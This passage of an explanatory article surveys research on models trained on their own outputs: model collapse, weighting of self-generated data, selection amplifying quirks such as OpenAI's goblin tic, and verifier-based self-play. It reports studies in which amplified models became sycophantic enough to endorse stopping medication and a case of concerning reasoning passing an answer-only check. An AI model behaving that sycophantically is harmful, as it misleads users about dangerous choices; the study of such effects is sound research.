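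Modern networks have more parameters than these classical models, often more than they have training examples. Garg and colleagues studied linear regression in that setting. When the model fits its training answers exactly, the golden-ratio weight is again best. Ridge regression, which penalises large parameters, shrinks the model's answers a little each round, and a successor trained on those answers shrinks them further. The best weight on outside data is instead between one half and 1. It rises as the signal gets stronger relative to the noise, and it approaches 1 as the penalty grows. If only some inputs receive fresh outside answers and the developer pools all the data, collapse is unavoidable in some cases.

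### When the examples carry no labels of origin

All of these weights require the developer to know which examples the model generated. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analysed what happens without that knowledge. Their developer keeps all data, adds a mixed batch each round and treats every example alike. Let α_t be the generated share of the batch in round t, and s_t the batch's share of the whole pool once it has been added. For a Gaussian, the model converges to the truth if and only if

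Σ (1 − α_t) s_t = ∞.

Each term is the fresh outside data added in that round, as a share of the pool. With batches of equal size, s_t is roughly 1/t. If 1% of every batch comes from outside, the sum is about 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the model converges. It still converges if the outside share falls towards zero as slowly as 1/ln t. If the share falls as 1/√t, the sum is finite and some error always remains.

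However, convergence can be extremely slow. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) derives the same behaviour for the mean of almost any distribution, and its recursion explains the slowness. For a constant generated share α, round t multiplies the old squared error by ((t − 1 + α)/t)² and adds new sampling noise divided by t². The old error therefore shrinks as t^(−2(1−α)), because the generated examples keep reproducing it, while averaging reduces the noise as 1/t. The total error falls at the slower of these two rates, which is 1/t when α is below ½ and t^(−2(1−α)) when α is above ½.

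When fewer than half of the new examples are generated, pooling them with the outside examples raises the error by only a constant factor over clean data. When more than half are, that factor grows with the size of the dataset. Halving the error takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is generated, and about 10^15 times as much when 99% is. In Turgeman and Tirer's simulations, which began with 20 outside examples and added batches of ten, the error rose before it fell, by 25% when 90% of each batch was generated and by 62% when 99% was.

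They also calculated how much it helps to know which examples were generated. If the pool held a million examples and 90% to 95% of each batch was generated, a developer who could pick out the outside examples would get an effective sample about 1,000 times larger than one who couldn't. The benefit is smaller at 99% because there is less outside data to find.

Even partial knowledge of which data is self-generated helps. For example, a developer may know that the first batch contains no generated data because it is web text that predates the model. Amin and colleagues give that batch full weight and every later batch a weight of 1 − α. They prove that this beats weighting all batches equally when α is close enough to 1.

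In classification, pooling can fail altogether. Amin and colleagues constructed a case with one rare kind of input that the first training set has a fair chance of missing. If the set misses it, the model must guess the input's label and may guess wrong. In later batches, each appearance of the rare input then carries the model's wrong label with probability α and the true label with probability 1 − α. The model predicts whichever label is in the majority, so it recovers only if the true labels catch up at some point. For α = 0.75, there is a one-half chance that the wrong labels take the lead immediately and never lose it, however much data arrives.

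A better algorithm avoids this problem. The developer still has the previous model and can check how it would have labelled each input. Any label that differs from the model's must have come from outside. Learning from those disagreements drives the error to zero as long as some of the labels come from outside. The proof assumes that outside labels are always correct, so every disagreement shows an error by the model. With human annotators, some disagreements would be the annotators' mistakes.

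Turgeman and Tirer tested their predictions on a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They trained the first model on 5,000 real images. Each of the next eight rounds added 5,000 more images, of which the previous model had generated 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%. They evaluated the models using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better.

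The first model scored 33.8, where lower is better. After the last round, the score was 9.7 with only real images, 13.5 with 25% generated images, above 27 with 75% and 39.7 with 100%. So every mixture that contained some fresh real images improved on the first model, although the training never distinguished real images from generated ones. Training on only the real images in each mixture would have given 10.3 in the 25% case and 13.8 in the 75% case, so the generated images worsened the score far more when they were the majority.

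The ordering matches the theory, but each mixture was run only once, for nine rounds. In the runs with many generated images, the score also stopped improving, which the theorem does not predict. From the fourth round on, the 75% run continued from the previous round's model instead of starting afresh, which may explain some of its poor result.

### Errors that do not average out

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This seems to contradict the results above, but the synthetic data is of a different kind. In that paper, it comes from a source that is wrong by a fixed amount, however much outside data the developer collects. In the results above, the generator's errors come from random sampling, and fresh data corrects them.

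For linear regression with d adjustable numbers, n examples and a synthetic share p, the error is approximately

σ² d/n + p² c²,

where σ² is the noise in the answers and c² is the average squared gap between the synthetic source's answers and the true ones. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. At p = 1%, though, the second term is only 0.0001 c². If σ² and c² are both 1 and d = 100, the two terms become equal at a million examples. With 10% synthetic data, they become equal at 10,000. The 1% result is therefore correct, but a developer would notice it only with a great deal of data or a very bad source.

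With any fixed weight on the synthetic data, the error can't fall below a certain level, and Dohmatob and colleagues find that the best weight approaches zero as the dataset grows.

The golden-ratio rule can make this kind of error worse, because it sets w, the weight on outside data, to minimize random error only. Suppose each round's generated examples are off by a fixed amount b, on top of the model's existing error. The total offset B then satisfies B = (1 − w)(B + b), so it settles at b(1 − w)/w. With equal numbers of outside and generated examples, the recommended w is 0.618, which gives an offset of 0.618b. With ten generated examples per outside one, the recommended w is 0.270, which gives 2.7b. Larger samples reduce only the random error, so the best weight on self-generated data falls as the datasets grow.

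### From theorems to language models

Sampling error alone is probably a small problem for a large language model's common patterns. A corpus may contain a word millions of times, so chance barely changes its frequency from one round to the next. The error depends on the number of examples of each pattern, so a fact or phrase that appears 100 times will vary by about 10% per round, even in a corpus of trillions of tokens. Drift of this kind would show first in rare knowledge and unusual styles, which an average score over common tasks may miss.

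The exact weights are unlikely to carry over to language models. The formula from He and colleagues assumes a model that fits the true distribution, examples drawn independently, and an error measured as distance from the true parameters. Language models meet none of these conditions exactly, and their mistakes are partly systematic. Garg and colleagues drop the requirement for more examples than parameters, but only for linear models.

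Direct tests on language models are small by current standards. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on a mix of children's stories and stories generated by an earlier GPT-2 model. Even moderate shares of GPT-2 stories made the models improve more slowly as data was added. The researchers expected the improvement to level off eventually, but the experiment did not go far enough to show it. The "real" stories were also generated, by a larger language model called Mixtral. The experiment is still a fair test of discounting a model's own outputs, because Mixtral's stories are outside data for the GPT-2 model.

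Models trained on the public web learn from one another's outputs as well as their own. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network, with an arrow from each source to every model that trains on it. A source is stable if it never updates, as with natural data or a frozen model. A model that trains only on itself has no path from a stable source, and it collapses. It also degrades any model that learns from it, even one that also has a stable source. A model's error stays under control if everything it learns from traces back to a stable source. A developer who avoids training on its own model's outputs can therefore still pick up drift from another model's.

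The theorems also assume that models sample outputs at the probabilities they assign to them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that they sampled at random in all their experiments, and they leave deterministic generation for future work. Deployed language models often run at settings that favour likely words. In the extreme case, a model always picks the most likely word, so the model that preferred "but" 70% of the time would write it every time, and its successor would learn to do the same after one round. The average push is then no longer zero, and the model moves in a consistent direction instead of drifting.

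## When training on its own outputs strengthens a model's quirks

A decoding setting that favours likely words is one form of *selection*, which is any step that keeps or rewards some outputs more than others before training. Filters, reward models and users' ratings are other forms, and they can favour a quirk that is still rare. Even a slight preference can compound over repeated rounds of training.

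### How selection compounds

Suppose 2% of a model's answers mention a goblin, and a filter keeps those answers 1.2 times as often as the rest. The odds of a goblin are 2 to 98 before filtering and 2.4 to 98 afterwards. If the next model copies the filtered data exactly, it starts from the new odds, and the filter multiplies them by 1.2 again. After t rounds,

odds_t = s^t × odds_0,

where s is how many times as often the filter keeps an answer with the quirk. The share of answers with goblins only rises from 2% to 2.4% in the first round, which is easy to miss, but it reaches 11% after 10 rounds and 44% after 20. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a more general result: a model that keeps retraining on curated outputs moves towards the outputs its curators prefer.

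Outside data holds the quirk back. Let a share a of each round's training data be the original data, in which goblins stay at p₀ = 2%. If the current model mentions goblins in a share p of its answers, the share for the next model is

p_next = a p₀ + (1 − a) × s p / (1 + (s − 1) p).

The fraction at the end is the share of goblins after filtering. While p is small, its denominator is close to 1, so each round multiplies the model's own goblins by about (1 − a)s and adds a few from the original data. If (1 − a)s is below 1, the quirk stays near its original level. If it is above 1, the quirk grows until it is common. The change comes at

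a = 1 − 1/s,

which is about 17% for s = 1.2.

| Share of original data (a) | Where a 2% quirk settles, s = 1.2 | Where it settles, s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 43% | 71% |
| 20% | 7% | 42% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 3.8% |

Discounting self-generated data works by raising a, the outside examples' share of the total training weight. With 100 outside examples and 900 self-generated ones at full weight, a is 10%, which is enough to contain a preference of up to s = 1.11. Giving each self-generated example a weight of 0.1 raises a to 53% and the limit to 2.1. If the number of self-generated examples then grows to 9,900 at the same weight, the limit falls to 1.10.

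All of this assumes that a model trained on data with 2.4% goblins then writes 2.4% goblins. In real training, the model's rate can end up lower or higher than the rate in the data. The preference can also change as the quirk spreads, since a user who liked the first goblin may tire of them by the tenth.

### The goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time. The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation traced much of it to "Nerdy", an optional personality whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

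The instructions explained part of this. To explain the rest, researchers compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored outputs with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. They also tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although the reward applied only with the instructions. The researchers then searched the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". They identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

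OpenAI uses these findings to describe a feedback loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Some of its answers then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit.

The researchers measured the concentration of goblin mentions in Nerdy, the reward's preference for them, the parallel rise, and their presence in the SFT data. They inferred that the habit spread from Nerdy training to other conversations, and the parallel rise supports this well. The evidence that the SFT examples strengthened the habit is weaker, because OpenAI describes no comparison with a model trained without them. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. But its training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward may still have been contributing. The 76.2%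 figure counts datasets without giving the size of the preference in each, so it does not provide a value for s.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the model's prompt in Codex, its coding tool. A general discount on self-generated SFT examples would have weakened the last step of the loop, but the reward would have kept encouraging goblin mentions. Filtering by word addressed the problem more directly, though it only works for quirks that someone has already noticed.

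### Planting a trait and watching it

An experiment can separate copying from selection. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) planted traits in models, then trained each successive model on the previous one's outputs, in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The seven traits were mystical bliss, misalignment (here, reckless financial advice), hopelessness, superstitious faith in luck, sycophancy, pessimism about Nvidia's stock, and contempt for humanity.

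They first fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples showing the trait. This seed model answered questions about personal dilemmas, and its answers became the training data for the next model. In the standard setup, every round restarted from the initial model. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100 on 12 test questions. The researchers counted a run as amplification if its score was at least 15 points above the seed model's at any time from the fourth round on.

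In supervised fine-tuning, traits mostly persisted or faded. With enough data, the bliss trait stayed roughly constant for 20 rounds. Traits sometimes grew, but small changes in the setup could reverse this. The luck trait grew when the seed model had trained on 24 examples, but with 26 it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. Results were similar when the models wrote free-form documents, a small-scale imitation of pretraining on web text. Only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification, and the clearest cases used 30 documents per round. With 50, the trait persisted or faded.

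The researchers then repeated SFT settings that had produced amplification. When they kept the same seed model but used new random numbers for later rounds, 43 of 170 runs amplified again, 36 of them for hopelessness. When they also retrained the seed model, 1 of 170 did. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples was enough to turn a barely affected model into a strongly affected one, so a retrained seed model often never acquired the trait and had nothing to amplify. This explains some of the drop, so the 1 in 170 result makes amplification look somewhat more fragile than it is.

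These results fit the arithmetic. No step in the SFT loop prefers answers with the trait, so s is 1. Copying is imperfect, and each restart pulls the model back towards its initial behaviour. Suppose training closes only a fraction c of the gap between the starting model and the data. A model that restarts from the initial one then ends up at

(1 − c) p₀ + c × (share in the data),

which has the same form as mixing in a share 1 − c of original data. Restarting can therefore limit a quirk even when the training data contains no outside examples.

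### Preferring the newest outputs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gave the opposite result. The researchers imagined users who always prefer the latest model, so in each round the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. Training then continued from the latest model's weights. Since the latest model has more of the planted trait, this design favors the trait even though nobody asks for it.

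Under this setup, traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings. Bliss grew strongly, contempt for humanity moderately, and misalignment slightly. Traits also grew when the rejected answers came from the model one generation before the one that wrote the chosen answers, rather than from the initial model.

When each round restarted from the initial model, the growth mostly vanished. The exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each round, but its scores stopped rising after the second round. Continuing from the latest weights was not enough by itself to cause growth. The researchers found no amplification when they did this with documents and no preference pairs.

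DPO's objective would, in theory, amplify a trait even with restarts. Let D be the amount by which the trait's log-odds in the latest model exceed those in the initial model, and β the strength of DPO's penalty for moving away from a reference. In this experiment the reference was always the model that began the round. If training reached the exact optimum of the objective, the next gap would be

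(1 + 1/β) D when continuing, and D/β when restarting.

At β = 0.1, one of the values tested, the gap would grow elevenfold or tenfold. Real rounds probably stop far short of this optimum. If so, a restarted model can move only one round's distance from the initial model, while a continued model moves further with each round. This would explain why more training per round produced some growth despite the restarts. It also means that restarting may not prevent growth if each round is long enough.

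Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many DPO rounds build on one another. But developers continue from earlier models to keep those models' improvements. A developer who restarts has to reproduce the improvements from stored data and choose a starting model that does not already have the quirk.

### When a stronger trait makes a worse model

Most of the amplified models became less coherent. The lucky SFT model ended up writing little except lucky emojis, and hopeless models repeated apologies. A developer would quickly notice such output, which gives some protection against extreme traits.

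The models amplified for sycophancy were an exception. They settled into repetitive praise but stayed fluent enough to endorse dangerous plans, such as stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. The DPO models also kept fairly high coherence scores, though their sentences became much shorter. A developer who checked only for coherence could miss both problems.

The experiments used Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters, small datasets and single-turn questions. Nearly all the training data came from the models themselves, while real pipelines mix in much other data. The planted traits were extreme. A milder trait, such as a slight warmth in tone, might grow for longer before it damaged a model's answers, and users might well prefer it. The finding that continual preference training can amplify a trait seems more reliable than the exact frequencies, which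 changed with small adjustments to the data.

### Biases the first model already has

Iterated learning, a theory of how culture evolves, seems to contradict the SFT results. The theory comes from research on human language, where each person learns from sentences that the previous person produced. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proved that a chain of such learners amplifies the biases they start with.

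Every learner starts with the same prior P₀(h), which gives a probability to each hypothesis h about how to write. It sees data d from its predecessor and updates by Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) P₀(h).

The learner then picks the most probable hypothesis and generates data from it for the next learner. According to the theorem, the chain eventually settles on a hypothesis at a peak of the prior. If a filter rules out some hypotheses, the chain settles on a peak among the remaining hypotheses.

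Suppose formal writers use "however" 70% of the time and "but" 30%, and casual writers do the reverse. Each learner starts with a prior of 80% on the formal style, gets one word, and picks the style with the higher score. If the word is "but", the formal style scores 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the casual style 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the learner still picks formal. The word "however" favors the formal style even more, so every learner picks formal from the first round on.

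If each learner instead picks a style at random, in proportion to its probability, the formal style returns to its prior level of 80% in the long run, and the bias is not exaggerated. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) describes such a chain of learners as a Gibbs sampler, a procedure whose draws settle into a fixed distribution.

The amount of data also matters. With a prior of 60%, a learner that picks the likelier style would follow whichever word it saw, and the chain would spend half its time on each style. More examples weaken the prior's influence further. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) gave each model 50,000 passages from the previous one, far more than human experiments typically use. This slowed the amplification of biases but did not stop it.

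Ren and colleagues tested the idea by having language models extend a list of acronyms. In each round, the model saw its own earlier examples and wrote 20 more. Language models tend to prefer common words, and when 4 of the first 20 acronyms spelled common words, the share rose to 94% by the end. When a filter passed on only acronyms that were not common words, the share ended at 25%. In a separate experiment with Llama-2-7B, repeated DPO on the model's own answers made them longer and longer. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed this growth while keeping the answers helpful, but too strict an instruction made them less helpful.

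The theory and the planted-trait experiments are about different quirks. In the theory, every learner starts from the initial model's prior, much as in a restart. The theory predicts that the initial model's biases will grow and that a planted trait, which is improbable under that prior, will usually fade. The second prediction is close to what Roe and colleagues saw in SFT. Restarting from a fixed model therefore works against quirks that arise during later training, but it may do nothing about a bias that model already has.

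### Most likely answers and the limit on amplification

Many systems do something similar to picking the most probable hypothesis when they answer. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives the example of photographs that don't show whether a woman is a doctor or a nurse. In the existing data, 67% of them are labeled "nurse". A model that always gives the likelier label will label every new photograph "nurse". If its labels double the size of the dataset, the share of "nurse" labels rises to 83%. If the model instead samples its labels at the learned rate, the share stays at 67%.

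Milder settings have the same effect over more rounds. A common *temperature* of 0.8 raises the odds between two words to the power 1/0.8 = 1.25. A model that prefers "but" to "however" by 70% to 30% would write "however" 26% of the time at this setting, and only 7% after five rounds of exact copying. This kind of selection favours whatever is already common in each context, so rare mentions of goblins would disappear unless something else rewarded them.

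Taori and Hashimoto also derived a limit on amplification. Let people add m examples to the dataset each round and the model k, and let δ be the largest gap between the bias in a model's training data and the bias in its outputs. If b is the model's eventual excess over the human data, the dataset's excess approaches b × k/(m + k), because only the model's share carries it. The model adds at most δ to this, so

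b ≤ b × k/(m + k) + δ, which gives b ≤ δ (m + k)/m.

When the model supplies 80% of new examples, the limit is five times δ. For the goblins with s = 1.2, δ is about 4.6 percentage points, the most that filtering can raise the share in one round. With 10% original data, the limit is ten times that, or about 46 points. The share actually rises by 41 points, from 2% to 43%.

The size of δ varied greatly between tasks. In a photo-labelling task with 50% dogs, the share of dog labels rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds when the model labelled 80% of new images. In a task of naming the people in pictures, δ was large from the start. In categories where 70% of the people in the data were women, the first model answered "female" 90% of the time. That share rose to 97% after 16 rounds, or to 95% when humans labelled half of the new pictures.

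They also compared ways of generating text with GPT-2. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation, while nucleus sampling draws at random from the likely words. After repeated training with beam search, the average number of quotation marks per output, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7. With nucleus sampling, it rose from 0.4 to 0.6. Deliberately overfitting the beam-search model lowered its final average to 0.8, but its text became less coherent and it copied more from its training data.

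This helps to explain a result about political bias. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on news articles divided equally between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then trained each later generation of the model on articles that the previous one had generated deterministically. A classifier labelled 46.8% of the model's articles as right-leaning before any fine-tuning and 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles. The share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation. The text also became repetitive, and by the tenth generation much of it was incoherent.

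Adding back a random 10% of the human articles in each round kept the text readable and brought the right-leaning share down to 41.9% by the tenth generation. In another experiment that used the same measure, all the human articles were centrist, and the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. In both experiments, the output moved towards the mix in the human articles. Outside data pulls a model towards the mix in that data, so it corrects a bias only if it is more balanced than the model.

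The second experiment also shows that a bias can grow without text quality declining. The researchers found further signs that growing bias and declining quality are separate problems. Of GPT-2's 9,216 output neurons in the layers they examined, changes in 3,243 tracked the bias and changes in 1,033 tracked text quality, with 389 in both groups. Two unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 364 by chance.

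A simulation by Wang, Wu and colleagues isolates the effect of selection. They repeatedly fitted a probability curve to 100,000 samples from the previous curve, so sampling error was tiny. The curve stayed stable under ordinary fitting, but it narrowed every round when they weighted each sample by its probability under the previous curve. This weighting in effect squares the model's probabilities, which favours the outputs it already produces most often.

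### When users change the data

A deployed model's behaviour also affects who uses it. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, simulated a service that loses the users it serves badly and trains on its answers to those who remain. For a news-writing task, they reduced the share of prompts from left-leaning articles, which represented the disadvantaged group, from 40% to 22% over three rounds. For comparison, they ran the same schedule with human-written continuations.

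| Llama-3.1-8B after three rounds | Right-leaning output, human-written data | Right-leaning output, self-generated data |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 55.9% | 55.9% |
| Continuing from the latest model | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Retraining from the base model | 60.9% | 64.9% |

Bias rose by 4 or 5 points even with human data, so the changing mix of prompts accounts for that much of the increase. Self-generated data added another 11.6 points when training continued from the latest model, but about two-thirds less, 4 points, when each round restarted. Keeping all the earlier data, including the original human articles, slowed the growth in bias but did not reverse it.

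Wang, Cai and colleagues sampled the training data from the model's full probability distribution, so deterministic generation cannot have caused this growth directly. But they tested each model on deterministic continuations, where a small change in probability can change the whole output, and this may have made the growth look larger. Text quality also fell, and the classifier of political leaning was trained on human articles, so it may have misjudged the worse text. A 15-point rise in this test need not mean an equally large change in the model's probabilities.

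Not every bias grew. In mathematics, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard problems narrowed, which the researchers call a decrease in *disparate bias*, but it narrowed only because accuracy fell overall.

Even with half of a smaller Qwen model's outputs replaced by a Llama model's, the right-leaning share rose from 62% to 72% when training continued from the latest model.

In a preliminary experiment with DPO, Wang, Cai and colleagues got a different result from Roe and colleagues. The right-leaning share fell slightly over three rounds, from 63.1% to 61.3%, even though training continued from the latest model. Wang's team had chosen the better answer in each pair by text quality, regardless of its age or politics. DPO strengthens whatever the chosen answers contain more of than the rejected ones, and in these pairs that was mainly fluency.

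## Self-play and self-training with an outside check

Training on selected outputs reinforces whatever the selection favours, so developers try to select correct answers. In mathematics, programming and games, the agent can generate all of the data while a program or a set of rules determines which outputs are reinforced.

### Generate, test, keep, train

The simplest such design is *rejection sampling*. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program tests them, and the model trains to imitate the ones that pass. In STaR, from 2022, the model also retried problems it got wrong with the correct answer as a hint, then trained on the reasoning that led to that answer, with the hint removed. ReST-EM, from 2023, dropped the hints and sampled dozens of answers per problem. Both methods restarted training from the original model each round. ReST-EM brought gains over several rounds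 in mathematics, but in programming most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds made the model worse.

The average gradient over a model's unfiltered outputs is zero. A check changes that. Let r(x) be 1 if output x passes and 0 if it fails. Training only on the passes gives an average push of

Σ p(x) r(x) ∇ log p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) r(x) = ∇ P(pass),

so the update raises the model's pass rate. The new information is in r(x). If a model is right a quarter of the time and cannot tell which answers are right, learning that one passed provides log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and learning that one failed provides about 0.4 bits. The sum 47 + 38 = 85 is equally correct in a textbook and in the agent's own output, so once it has passed, it can carry full weight.

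In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) describe a model that could often produce a good answer without being able to pick it out. They trained a small transformer to predict the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, a standard calculation in linear algebra. Its top answer was within 1% of the truth for 20% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that close for 60% of matrices, but the candidate it gave the highest probability was that close for only 19%.

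For many problems, such as factoring a large number, checking an answer is easier than finding one. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report preliminary evidence that rewards based on this difference keep improving a model, without the later decline they found with rewards based on the model's own confidence.

### How accurate the check has to be

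Real checks make mistakes, and Feng and colleagues worked out how many they can make. Let p be the share of generated labels that are wrong, φ the share of right labels that the check keeps, and ψ the share of wrong labels that it keeps. If there are only two possible labels, the right ones outnumber the wrong ones after filtering when

(1 − p) φ > p ψ, which means p < φ / (φ + ψ).

For a family of simple classifiers with unlimited data, the researchers proved that the trained model is always right below this threshold and always wrong above it. With no filter, φ and ψ are both 1, so the threshold is 50%. A check that keeps 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones raises the threshold to 75%.

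They then filtered the eigenvalue model's answers with checks of varying quality and trained new models on up to 10 million of the answers that passed. With no filter, the new model was less accurate than the one that generated its data. With a perfect check, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model matched the original when the check kept every right answer and about 54% of the wrong ones, which left a dataset where only about a third of the answers were right. Such a poor filter was probably enough because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, whereas with only two possible labels, all wrong answers to a question are the same.

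A model that writes well is not necessarily good at checking another model's outputs. In a news-summarisation test, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on an eighth of a dataset and had it summarise all the articles. Training on the eighth of its summaries closest to the human-written ones produced a better model than training on the whole human-written dataset. When a fine-tuned Llama-3, which wrote better summaries, selected the training summaries by the probability it assigned to each, the resulting model was about as good as one trained on a random selection.

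Over many rounds, the check's consistent errors matter more than its random ones. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a verifier that accepts an example if it is close enough to the verifier's own estimate. They proved for linear regression that the model converges to this estimate as the filtered datasets grow, whether or not the estimate is correct.

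Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimates centre on 10.5, and the model starts at 9. If each round closes 30% of the gap between the model and the verifier, the model reaches 9.45, then 9.77, then 9.99. Its error is close to zero after three rounds, but further training moves it towards 10.5, and after ten rounds it is at 10.46. A stricter verifier would bring it to 10.5 sooner. A developer with a slightly biased check may therefore do best to stop early, but needs separate outside data to tell when the gains have ended.

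Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own images. In each round, a second network, trained on 60,000 real digits, acted as a filter and kept the most realistic 10%. The generator's FID fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained directly on the 60,000 images. Quality deteriorated severely without the filter, and the gains stopped early or reversed when the filter was trained on fewer real images. Much of the improvement must have come from the 60,000 images through the filter.

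The size of the rounds also matters. In *Spend Wisely*, a 2025 study of mathematical reasoning, a reward model filtered the data. Performance improved and then degraded when rounds stayed the same size. It generally kept rising when rounds grew, although some of these runs declined after very long training.

### What a passing answer can hide

A check on only the final answer can pass unsound reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 60% of yes-or-no questions and guesses on the other 40%. It gets all of the 60% right and half of the 40%, so a quarter of the answers that pass contain unsound reasoning. With four options, the share falls to a seventh, and with open numerical answers, a guess is rarely right. A proof checker such as Lean avoids the problem by verifying every step.

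The outside check also doesn't test style. A correct answer gets the same mark from a calculator whether or not it mentions a goblin, so checking answers this way doesn't reward mentioning goblins. But if only one of 64 attempts at a hard problem passes, all of that attempt's habits enter the training data at full weight. A habit that tends to accompany correct answers, such as writing at length, will become more common even if it does nothing to make them correct.

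A model can produce disturbing reasoning and still answer correctly. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained several models on problems with automatically checked answers and found that Llama-3.1-8B occasionally wrote what they call concerning chains of thought. The reward depended on the answer and its format, so it did not discourage such text.

Rejection sampling also changes which problems the model practises. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, 100 attempts at each will add about 90 examples of the easy problem and one of the hard problem. Developers correct for this by weighting problems by difficulty. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes a system that makes eight attempts at each problem and drops the problems it always or never solves. It then samples easy, medium and hard problems with weights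 of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. These weights also discount self-generated data, but they are based on difficulty rather than authorship.

### Search, then imitate

A game with fixed rules checks a whole sequence of actions at once. AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and returns a probability p(a) for each legal move a, together with an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, the program explores hundreds of continuations. It spends more of them on moves that the network favours and on moves that lead to positions with high estimates. The share of the search that went to each move, π(a), then determines which move it plays. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, and training minimises

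(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term teaches the network to predict who wins, and the second teaches it to imitate the search.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that the move wins a piece and spends 60% of its visits on it. Training moves the network's probability towards 60%, which stores the result of the search in the network, so the next search starts from a better guess and can look further. Most continuations stop before the end of the game, so the search has to rely on the network's own estimate v of the outcome. An error in v could mislead the search, but the results of finished games keep correcting v.

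AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, also tested each newly trained network before using it to generate games. The network had to win more than 55% of its games against the current best network. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated its network continually.

The result z shows only who won against this particular opponent, and in self-play the opponent shares the agent's weaknesses. In 2022, researchers trained an adversary against KataGo, a superhuman Go program based on AlphaZero's design. The adversary won nearly all its games by steering into positions that KataGo misjudged, although human amateurs could easily beat the adversary.

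### Keeping older opponents

An agent that trains only against its latest version can also cycle through the same strategies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to an agent that always plays rock is paper, the best reply to paper is scissors, and the best reply to scissors is rock. The fourth agent is identical to the first, even though each agent always beats the one before it. A developer who tested each agent only against its predecessor would not detect the cycle.

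In *fictitious play*, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951, the agent plays the best reply to the average of all past strategies instead. After t rounds, each past strategy has a weight of 1/t, so new strategies change the average less and less, as new batches do when developers keep all their old data. In rock-paper-scissors, the agent still switches between moves, but it stays with each one for longer and longer, and the overall share of each move approaches one third. No opponent can exploit that mixture. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the averages converge to optimal play in every finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. The latest strategy may still be easy to beat, because the guarantee covers only the average. *Fictitious self-play*, from 2015, adapted the method to agents that learn by playing. One part of the agent learns the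 best reply, and another imitates the agent's average past behaviour.

Equal weights waste effort on opponents that the agent already beats. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top rank of human players in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, used *league training*. The league kept frozen copies of earlier agents and often chose opponents with probability proportional to

(1 − win rate)^k.

With k = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time has a weight of 0.25, and one it beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01. The agent keeps training against an old version as long as that version can still win. The league also included *exploiters*, agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, much as the adversary did with KataGo.

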